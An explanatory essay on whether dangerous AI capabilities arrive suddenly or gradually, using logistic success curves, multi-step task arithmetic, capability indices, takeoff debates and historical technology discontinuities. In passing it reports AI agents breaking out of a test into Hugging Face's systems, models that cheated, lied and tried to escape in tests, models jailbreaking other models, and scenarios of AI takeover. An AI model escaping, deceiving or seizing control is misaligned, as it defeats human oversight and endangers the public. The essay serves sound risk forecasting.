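# Will dangerous AI capabilities arrive suddenly or gradually, and can warnings of misuse be checked?

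## What can be sudden and what can be gradual

Forecasters disagree about whether the ability to do serious damage with artificial intelligence (AI) will appear abruptly, perhaps between one model and the next, or build up visibly over years. If it builds up gradually, failed attempts and small attacks will come first, and governments and companies can strengthen their defences in response. If it appears abruptly, they may have no unmistakable evidence of the danger until a disaster happens.

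In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day), warned of "serious" risks, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). The debate over whether AI progress will be sudden is older. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) began to collect the reasons for expecting a jump because she thought years of argument had changed hardly anyone's mind. Part of the trouble may be that "sudden" can describe several different things, so two people can expect the same events and still disagree about whether to call them sudden.

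### Four quantities

Four things can change at different speeds: a model's underlying skill, such as its general ability at chemistry or programming; its success rate at a given harmful task, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer network; the number of people who can obtain the model and use it for that task; and the harm they do. Each of the last three depends partly on the one before it.

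An AI system's skill can grow gradually while its success rate rises suddenly. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical system that gains one IQ point a day. Despite this steady gain, it goes from sometimes outwitting people to doing so reliably in a fairly short period. The essay is about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but the point applies equally to a criminal who uses a model as a tool.

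Access to a model can change suddenly even when its skill does not. A company can keep a finished model among a few testers for months and then open it to the public in an afternoon. The model is no more skilled that day, but the number of people who can use it may go from hundreds to many millions. By 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries. The jump in access is hardest to reverse with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall it. Users can also more easily remove its safeguards, the measures that stop or detect harmful use. Access can also lag behind skill. A model may become much better at hacking, but the number of potential attackers will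 barely change if its developer admits only a few trusted organisations.

Harm depends on how many people want to hurt others, what materials they can get, and how well their targets defend themselves, all of which have little to do with the model. Even when the chance of harm rises smoothly, the harm itself can come in sudden jumps. Suppose ten groups a year attempt some attack and each succeeds 1% of the time. On average, one attack succeeds per decade. If the success rate climbs to 10%, the average becomes one a year. The same climb would produce a smooth rise in losses from a minor fraud attempted thousands of times. But if the attack kills thousands, the public would see nothing for years and then a catastrophe, which many would call sudden even though the odds had risen gradually.

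Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the think tank RAND similarly separate technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They find that forecasters of human-level AI often seem to disagree because they are predicting different things, but that much disagreement remains even when they use the same definition.

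### From steady skill to abrupt success

A common way to describe the step from skill to success is the logistic curve:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(s − b)))

P is the probability that an attempt at the task succeeds, s is the model's skill, and b is the task's difficulty, in the same units as skill. The steepness a is positive and sets how sharply P rises with skill, and exp is the exponential function. P is 50% when skill equals difficulty, close to zero when skill is well below difficulty, and close to 100% when it is well above.

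P reaches 10% when a(s − b) is about −2.2 and 90% when it is about +2.2, so skill must rise by about 4.4/a units between the two. If skill rises at a steady one unit a year, this takes about 4.4 years when a = 1 and about 1.5 years when a = 3.

| Years before or after skill equals difficulty | Success rate, a = 1 | Success rate, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years before | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 year before | 27% | 5% |
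| Skill equals difficulty | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year after | 73% | 95% |
| 2 years after | 88% | 99.8% |

Skill rises equally steadily in both columns, but success rates follow quite different paths, so someone who tracked only skill could not tell which column applied. The steep case also leaves less time for warning. Suppose that testers start to take notice when a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Going from there to one in ten takes about 2.4 years if a = 1, and under ten months if a = 3.

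The units of skill are arbitrary, so the steepness a means nothing on its own. The length of the climb in success depends on a multiplied by the speed at which skill grows, and doubling either shortens the climb by the same amount. A short climb therefore doesn't prove that progress in skill accelerated.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation to compare models. In its version, the curve is steeper when the tasks in a test are closer in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do nearly all of them, but if they range from trivial to nearly impossible, the score rises gradually. Hacking, broadly defined, surely covers tasks of widely varying difficulty, since some targets have hardly any defences and others have excellent ones. The curve for a single well-defined attack could be much steeper,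 particularly if the attack has several steps that must all work. We can't measure *a* for a real attack with a biological weapon, because nobody would carry out the attacks needed to do so.

The formula also assumes that enough skill always brings the success rate close to 100%, which is doubtful for tasks with physical steps. If an attacker cannot obtain a necessary material, no amount of skill in the model removes that obstacle, and the success rate levels off below 100%.

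Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the other tools available, such as the internet. To take invented figures, if a novice would complete a dangerous laboratory procedure 5% of the time with a search engine and 15% of the time with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of three. A highly skilled model can give little uplift if the person could already do the task or if the model does not help with the step where people fail. In an uplift study, researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

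A threshold is a level of capability at which the possible harm or the developer's duties change. Some thresholds may exist in the world, such as the success rate at which an attack becomes worth a criminal's time. Others are set by companies in their own safety policies, which call for extra precautions once a model crosses them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. A model crosses a company's threshold at a single moment even if its capabilities improve smoothly, so an announcement that it has done so is weak evidence of a sudden jump in capability.

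### What a smooth index leaves out

Nobody observes skill directly, so researchers infer it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks usually scored by the percentage of correct answers. Any single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of skill. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Two strong recent models would both score close to 100% on an easy benchmark, so their scores would not show the difference between them either.

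A capability index avoids this by combining results on many benchmarks into one score per model. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks. The method estimates the parameters of the logistic curve from observed scores. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the model skills, benchmark difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduced them. A model gets a higher value by doing well on harder benchmarks, and two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The approach works because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together to a surprising degree, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out.

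The resulting numbers have no meaning in isolation. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale is designed to be linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the score. It gives the example of the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the same models' progress could appear as a straight line on the index and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons. Success at a harmful task may also be nonlinear, staying near zero over most of the scale and then rising within a few points.

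An index also averages over different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one that involves images. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, criticises any single index for reducing a varied set of abilities to one number. Epoch AI concedes that highly specialised models may score low while being very capable in their own field. This is a serious gap for assessing misuse, since a model trained mainly on biology might be the one to worry about and still rank low. Developers can also tune their models to the benchmarks, which pushes scores above real ability.

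A capability index is a reasonable way to detect that AI progress as a whole has sped up, but a poor way to detect that a single dangerous capability has appeared. A dangerous capability is a skill that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or hacking. Bengio and colleagues say that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, though they add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are.

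### Sudden is not soon, and gradual is not slow

Forecasters who want a stricter term than "sudden" use "discontinuity" for a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, usually stated in months or years of progress at the old rate. For example, *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* assumes that the time horizon doubles about every half-year, so a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, takes about five years. If the whole increase arrived within six months, five years of progress would have come in a tenth of the time. By this definition, the steep column in the table above contains no discontinuity in skill, because skill stays on its trend. The success rate would still surprise anyone who had extended its early values in a straight line.

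Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is largely an attempt to separate these two ideas, which people often confuse. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares continuous but fast progress to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps in height but would still be dangerous to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Such progress would be gradual in the mathematical sense, though few parliaments would consider it slow.

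How suddenly dangerous capabilities arrive is a separate question from when they arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that smarter-than-human AI would destroy humanity, write in the book's online supplement that the next qualitative advance might come tomorrow or in ten years (*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*). In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, they say their predictions are about endpoints and don't commit them to a particular pathway. Someone can consistently expect an abrupt change in the 2040s, or a gradual one that is over by 2028. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly helps estimate when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but it may reveal little about whether they will arrive suddenly.

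### Misuse, and systems that act against instructions

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues classify a system acting against its instructions under malfunctions, separate from malicious use. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) relays a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a bioweapon. This is a pure case of misuse, because somebody has to want the weapon.

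Public warnings often mix misuse by people with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* presents what technology leaders fear about "AI misuse". Its first item is a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a group of AI agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei is describing misaligned agents. His example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents, with no criminal directing them, broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

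Hacking skill matters both when a person misuses a model and when an agent ignores its instructions, so a test of that skill is evidence about both risks. Misuse also needs a person with a motive and access, so a developer can reduce it by limiting who gets the model. But an agent that ignores its instructions needs no outside user and can do damage from inside the developer's laboratory before anyone else has access. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore good evidence of what such models can do, but much weaker evidence about how many people would use them to attack somebody, or how soon.

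There are three main positions on misuse itself. Some people hold that dangerous capabilities will arrive suddenly, because steady gains in skill can produce an abrupt gain in what a model does reliably. Others hold that they will arrive gradually and with warning, because weaker models will produce partial successes and smaller harms before stronger ones produce large harms. A third group thinks attackers are held back by a lack of materials, practical experience and motive rather than capability, and that this will limit the harm even when models are very good.

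## The case that dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably." They grant that some measures of AI progress, including METR's time horizon, have followed a fairly smooth curve, but they argue that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. Their main example is nuclear fission. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, but at 1.01, a single neutron becomes about 21,000 after a thousand rounds. A little more uranium is enough to make this difference, even though the individual atoms behave as before.

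Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened to our ancestors. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. It grew by small steps, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Nobody knows which change mattered most, so nobody can tell how far AI is from an equivalent threshold. This is a single case, but the history of AI models offers a partial check on it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is equivalent to repeating the increase from chimpanzee to human brain size five or six times. The models improved enormously but did not pull far ahead of humans, so either size alone is not enough to cross the threshold or crossing it requires a still larger model. They allow for both possibilities, and also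 for the possibility that AI needs an entirely different design.

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online discussion of AI takeover whose title uses a slang word for explosive self-improvement, separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that AI capabilities will leap, and the second is that even gradual progress must at some point turn an AI that cannot take over into one that can. The second claim has a counterpart for misuse, which is that at some point a person with a model becomes able to carry out a mass-casualty attack. But this doesn't establish whether the change takes weeks or years.

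### Programmers, horses and chess players

The essay that imagined an AI gaining one IQ point a day responds to the philosopher Will MacAskill and others who think a sudden arrival is unlikely because progress has been gradual so far. It gives three cases in which steady improvement had an abrupt result.

The most recent example is programming. According to the essay, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was somewhat useful to programmers in February 2025, and nine months later Opus 4.5 revolutionised their work, although it was an ordinary improvement on earlier versions. The essay also quotes Andy Jones of Anthropic, who used to answer new colleagues' questions. He says language models became able to answer some of these questions one December, and six months later he was getting 80% fewer. These changes are fast, but "somewhat useful" and "revolutionised" are not measurements, and Jones's figure describes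 one person's job. The drop may also partly reflect the time his colleagues took to discover what the models could already do.

Jones also uses the example of horses. He argues that engines improved steadily for two centuries, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. *Livestock and Livestock Products*, a chapter of the 1959 US Census of Agriculture, shows a slower decline. The number of horses, mules and donkeys on farms fell by 60%, from 18.9 million in 1930 to 7.6 million in 1950. Horses in towns can't account for the difference, because with 7.6 million animals still on farms in 1950, a 90% fall would require at least 76 million in 1930. It took from 1920 to 1959 for the number to fall by nearly 90%.

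*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) helps explain why tractors took so long to replace horses. Tractors first replaced horses on large machines that needed several animals to pull them, while farmers kept using horses on small farms and for light equipment such as planters. In 1940 there was one tractor for every four farms, and by 1956 there was about one per farm. An individual farmer may well have switched within a season, but farmers switched decades apart. Would-be attackers also differ in their skills and targets, so an abrupt change for each of them could still add up to a gradual one for society.

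Chess allows a more exact test, because players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If G is a grandmaster's rating and C is a computer's, the grandmaster's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((C − G)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The essay has computers gaining 50 points a year, and a grandmaster going from winning 90% of games in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later. Taking these as expected scores, a score of 90% means that the grandmaster leads by 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382 points. Ten years at 50 points is 500 points, so the computer then leads by 118:

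E = 1/(1 + 10^(118/400)) ≈ 0.34

The grandmaster would still score about 34%. For that score to fall to 10%, the ratings would have to shift by 763 points, which would take a little over 15 years. The essay's rate may be slightly too low. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program for ordinary computers had a rating of 1631 in 1984 and surpassed human level by 2005. If human level means 2882, the highest rating recorded for a person, programs gained about 60 points a year, and the grandmaster would score 22% after ten years.

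The starting date also looks wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs on commercially available computers drew three matches with people in 2002 and 2003. If the best players and programs were level then, at a rate of 50 points a year the players would have scored 90% against the programs around 1995 and 10% around 2010. The reversal was real, but people had about fifteen years to notice it.

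The fifteen years cover only the climb past one strong opponent. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the research project AI Impacts estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to better than any human. The same climb took over 30 years in Go and about 20 in the video game StarCraft, where the end point was a high professional level. In classifying images, however, AI Impacts (2020) found only three years between untrained and trained human level. The climb has therefore been fast in some cases and slow in others, including chess, the essay's own example. Anyone who expects dangerous capabilities to make it in months needs a reason why they should differ from chess.

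### Tasks with many steps

One reason is that an attack usually has several steps. If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table shows the probability of success for ten steps, both without retries and when the attacker can retry each failed step once.

| Success rate per step | All ten steps succeed | All ten succeed, with one retry per step | Average steps completed before the first failure, without retries |
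|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 5.9 |
| 95% | 60% | 98% | 7.6 |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% | 9.5 |

If an AI system can't retry failed steps, a seemingly small rise in its success rate per step, from 80% to 99%, can turn a multi-step task it nearly always fails into one it nearly always completes.

How abrupt this is in calendar time depends on how quickly p rises. Suppose that each step follows the logistic curve with a = 1, and that skill grows by one unit a year. The success rate on a single step then takes 2.4 years to go from 1% to 10%, and another 4.4 years to reach 90%. For a task that requires ten such steps in a row, the success rate takes about ten months to go from 1% to 10%, and another 3.2 years to reach 90%. Requiring ten steps therefore shortens the later climb by only about a quarter, but it shortens the early period, when rare successes could serve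 as a warning, by two-thirds.

One objection is that real attackers can retry failed steps. Without retries, overall success rises from 10% to 90% as p rises from 79% to 99%. With one retry per step, the same increase happens as p rises from 55% to 90%. Retries therefore make the increase less steep, but they also let it begin with much less reliable models. They help only if the attacker notices the failure and can recover from it. A hacker can often rerun a failed command in seconds, unless it sets off an alarm. In a laboratory, a failed step may take weeks and use up material that is hard to replace.

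Testers who measure each step separately should see this coming. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* illustrates this with a sum whose answer has ten digits. The chance of getting every digit right seems to jump, while the number of correct digits rises gradually. Researchers have had a similar dispute over "emergent" abilities in language models. The last column of the table shows the same pattern for an attack, where failed attempts should get steadily further before whole attempts start to succeed. If testers looked for this progress and didn't find it before a model suddenly completed the task, the jump would need another explanation.

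The two sides agree on some of the history. The same article says that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol after many years of gradual improvement, though the win took the public by surprise. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that researchers can draw a smooth graph leading up to the win, but only afterwards. They have some evidence that even good forecasters fail to spot such trends in time. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July of that year. Such a surprise shows that the forecast was poor, but not that the skill improved suddenly.

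People can also see partial success and do nothing about it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list models that have cheated, lied and tried to escape in tests, and describe the world's response as "a collective shrug". Each incident was rare or contrived enough to dismiss, and people treated the next one as old news. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to respond badly even to a real disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a devastating bioweapon, AI companies might argue that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which examines cases including AI-caused pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, also finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response. People could waste a warning even if they had years of it, so these arguments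 support preparing early more than they support a sudden arrival.

### The last missing skill

The steps of an attack may require different skills, which may not improve together. Suppose an attack requires five skills, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at four of them but only 5% of the time at the fifth. The whole attack succeeds about 4% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.05). If a new version of the model raises the fifth skill to 95%, the attack succeeds about 77% of the time, even though the other four skills haven't changed.

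The essay with the IQ example applies this to an AI that could overpower humanity, whose skills would include copying itself out of its developer's computers, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. If one skill lags, the others keep improving, so the longer the last one takes, the more capable the AI will be once it has them all. The delay therefore wouldn't necessarily give researchers time to study the other skills safely. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory and the ability to keep learning as possible missing pieces. Humans have always had both, so human history can't show what would happen when an AI acquired them.

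A strong objection to the argument for suddenness is that a person misusing a model can supply the skill it lacks. This objection hardly applies to an AI acting alone. In the example above, an attacker who has already mastered the fifth skill doesn't need to wait for the new version, because the model's other four skills already give a success rate of 81%. Experts would become dangerous first and complete novices last, so the danger would arrive more gradually, but it would also begin sooner than a test with novices would suggest. The argument for suddenness is strongest where hardly any would-be attackers have the missing skill, or where attackers work alone and cannot recruit someone who has it.

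If this mechanism is at work, tests of separate skills should show high scores on nearly everything an attack requires and low scores on one or two skills. A rise in one of those low scores would then matter far more than the change in the average score indicates. But testers have to know which skills an attack requires. According to the essay, models have become fairly good at jailbreaking other models (getting them to ignore their safeguards) without any explicit training in it. A tester who had not thought of that skill would have missed it when it appeared.

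### New tools for an existing model

What a model can do depends partly on what it is given to work with, such as a search engine, a program that runs the code it writes, notes it can consult later, or a second copy that checks its work. A developer can therefore finish and test a model, and someone else can find months later that it can do much more. Testers' efforts to bring out a model's best performance are called elicitation, and when elicitation is weak, testers miss capabilities that others can find later.

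The retry column in the table above is an example. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the ten-step task 35% of the time. If somebody writes a program that detects a failed step and has the model retry it once, the success rate rises to 90% without any change to the model. Retrying is therefore an objection to the argument about many steps only if attackers have been able to retry all along, because a new retry tool would itself produce a jump in the success rate.

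Better tools may explain part of the change in programming. Much of the excitement was about Claude Code, a program through which Anthropic's models write and edit software, so it's hard to separate the effect of better tools from that of better models. A fix for poor long-term memory might also come as a tool that works with existing models. If those models are open-weight, anyone with a copy could use it.

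Testers can use the same tools as attackers, which limits the surprise. They can also leave a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous when it comes close to completing a task. It is hard to know how large the margin should be, because nobody can test a model with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

The other mechanisms mostly work through the release of a better model, which at least prompts testers to check for dangerous capabilities. A new tool may add such capabilities to an existing model without prompting new tests. This is more likely if the model's results already vary a lot with the tools it has, or if it succeeds occasionally or only with a lot of help from testers. A low score from such a model is weak evidence that it will stay safe.

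### AI that speeds up AI research

The remaining mechanism, a feedback loop in AI research, could speed up all the others. AI systems that are good at AI research could help build better systems, which would then be better at research. Yudkowsky and Soares call feedback loops a common cause of threshold effects, and their comparison with fission fits this mechanism best.

Suppose a model is four years of ordinary progress away from being able to guide a novice through an attack. If each year's worth of progress doubles the speed of research, the four years' worth takes 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or under two years in all. If each year's worth speeds up research by only 20%, it takes a little over three years. How suddenly the capability arrives therefore depends on the size of the speedup. Past trends are little help in estimating it, because for most of AI's history the systems contributed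 almost nothing to their own development. Smooth progress so far is therefore weaker evidence against this mechanism than against the others.

AI progress may speed up by less than an explosion would imply. If AI did 80% of the work on a new model instantly, but people still did the other 20% at their usual pace, the project would go only five times as fast. Experiments also need computer chips and time to run, and faster thinking doesn't directly supply either. Davidson forecasts a three-year climb to AI that can do all human jobs, followed by significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. This is very fast, but the process would still be plain to see for several years.

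An arrival within months would require much faster progress. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* considers what it would take for the time horizon to reach a full working year within six months. It would have to double every two or three weeks, rather than about every half-year. The essay considers the transformer, the 2017 design on which modern chatbots run, as a possible precedent. But even Yudkowsky and Soares concede that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was not a very large improvement over competing designs, although it made AI far more useful. The precedent is therefore doubtful, but it also dates from a time when people, rather than AI, did the research.

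Before this mechanism could make dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, AI would have to do a growing share of the work at AI companies, and new models would have to improve faster than the old trend. The essay with the IQ example proposes a specific early sign, a substantial AI research paper written by AI. The essay's guess is that AI could do most AI research nine to 12 months later. Sarma and colleagues call AI systems speeding up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The companies can best measure this share, but each may hesitate to be the only one to publish it, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. Outsiders would then have to infer it from indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues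 consider far less reliable.

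## The case that they arrive gradually, with warning

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual arrival in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he was revisiting arguments by the economist Robin Hanson and adding new ones. Christiano argues that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than how to do it well, so someone will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the later one would.

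Competition is a major reason to expect AI capabilities to arrive gradually. If a modest improvement to an AI system would earn a lot of money, some company will probably make it soon, and its rivals will copy it. A large jump would mean that every company had overlooked a series of smaller, profitable improvements. That is much less plausible with a dozen well-funded developers than with one.

Christiano was writing about AI in general, so applying his argument to misuse takes another step. Before a model can guide a novice through an attack that kills thousands, a slightly weaker model should be able to guide an expert through the same attack, or a novice through most of it. Some people will try to use the weaker model this way. Police should catch a few of them, others will fail halfway, and some will succeed at something smaller.

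I think this step is less secure than the rest.

AI companies compete to sell programming help and scientific advice. Dangerous capabilities draw on overlapping skills, so they should improve in small steps as a by-product. But weaker capabilities lead to smaller harms only if someone wants to use them. Criminals can profit from fraud and hacking at any scale, so even a model that helps only a little is useful to them, whereas hardly anyone profits from a small biological attack. A series of smaller harms is therefore a reasonable prediction for hacking but a much less certain one for biology.

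Small attacks don't always come first, even where they are more common. Suppose nine in ten AI-assisted attacks of some kind are minor and one in ten is a disaster. The first attack then has a 90% chance of being minor, but governments can easily dismiss one incident. The chance that the first three attacks are all minor is 0.9³, or about 73%.

### Gradual but fast

Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes 23 years. Even this "slow" scenario would therefore require faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Yudkowsky and Christiano later argued over the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", which means that if weaker AI systems arrive first and are already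 very useful, the world starts changing sooner.

Davidson's forecast of a three-year climb comes from a "compute-centric" framework, which ties what AI can do to the computing power behind it. This helps explain why the climb takes years, since companies need time to build data centres and make chips. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill likewise calls growth in computing power intrinsically slower and more controllable than progress in software.

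In the same comment, MacAskill clarifies that he expects a great deal of acceleration and considers it the key challenge. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will happen in one year. He gives a 10–20% probability to much larger intelligence explosions and says he could totally change his mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper he co-wrote, allows for decades of scientific and technological development within "years or months".

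Acceleration on this scale would greatly shorten the warning time. At four times the current rate, the rise from 1% to 10% success in the earlier example would take about seven months on the shallow curve instead of 2.4 years, and about ten weeks on the steep curve instead of ten months. At ten times the current rate, it would take about three months on the shallow curve and one month on the steep one.

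MacAskill leans towards thinking that faster AI progress now would be mildly good, though he says he goes back and forth. If the intelligence explosion came earlier, a shortage of computing power would slow it more, and society would notice the danger sooner. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether people can learn enough from the weaker systems that come first, and less about whether change will be fast. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that work done now, or later with the help of more capable AI, will be insufficient.

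### What earlier technologies did

If Christiano is right, technologies should seldom improve in sudden jumps. The most extensive check of this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped (AI Impacts, 2019). Many came in response to questions on Facebook and Quora, and *Discover* magazine reported that the project offered $50 to $500 for strong examples.

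For each case they pursued, the researchers chose something measurable, such as the height of the tallest structure, and worked out how fast it had been improving. They used that rate to calculate how many years early each advance came. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it came 95 years early.

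They recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. In 38 trends they found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the trends (32%).

| What the trend measures | Example | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Large jumps |
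|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| A technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Anything else | Total books produced | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Most of the jumps were in features that are good to have but not the main purpose of the product. Overall performance, which more people presumably try to improve, rarely jumped. This fits the argument from competition, although *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the effect of effort among the questions still to investigate. The pattern is less reassuring about misuse, because no company tries to make its model as good as possible at planning attacks, so that skill may jump as ship size did.

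Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures

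Three of the ten are weapons, which makes them relevant to a debate about harm. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The project that produced them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A criminal couldn't fund a project that size, but the company that trains the model a criminal uses might be able to.

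Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump. Grace makes the same point about missiles. These cases support the earlier point about measuring each step of an attack separately.

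The telegraph shows that a crude first version doesn't rule out a jump. Christiano is right that a worse version came first, but it was already good enough to transform the sending of short messages. The cable of 1858 worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, but for a message of 140 characters, the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend.

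### What the counts can and cannot tell

The researchers went looking for jumps, so 32% is far too high as an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a plausible big jump. If a third of these survived closer study, the share would be 8%, which the essay says may still be too high. AI Impacts may also have missed some jumps because it followed some trends for only short periods, but this bias is smaller than the one from looking for jumps.

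The average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, which suggests a chance of around 1% in any given decade. Grace still concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought. She also noticed that they often came with a change in the rate of progress. Of 15 trends whose growth changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one such change. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect progress to stay fast afterward.

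Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years' progress. But ten years is a very high bar for AI, since GPT-2 and GPT-4 were only about four years apart. Five years of progress in six months would be a jump of four and a half years, which AI Impacts would not have counted. The study is decent evidence against a leap of a century, but little evidence against a leap of three or four years, which could be enough to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one.

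### Releases, secrecy and missed signals

Companies release models in separate versions, so the public sees steps even if the underlying progress is smooth. This matters more when the steps are large. On the steep curve (a = 3), with skill rising by one unit a year and a release every six months, success at a task might go from 5% to 18%, 50%, 82% and then 95% over four releases, which leaves some time to react. If skill rose four times as fast, each release would add two units, and success could go from 0.2% to 50% in a single release.

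Rival developers would fill in some of these steps. Four equally good companies with evenly spaced releases would restore the original sequence, but with six weeks between steps instead of six months. If one company is well ahead, its rivals' releases don't fill in the missing steps, because they only repeat steps the leader has already taken.

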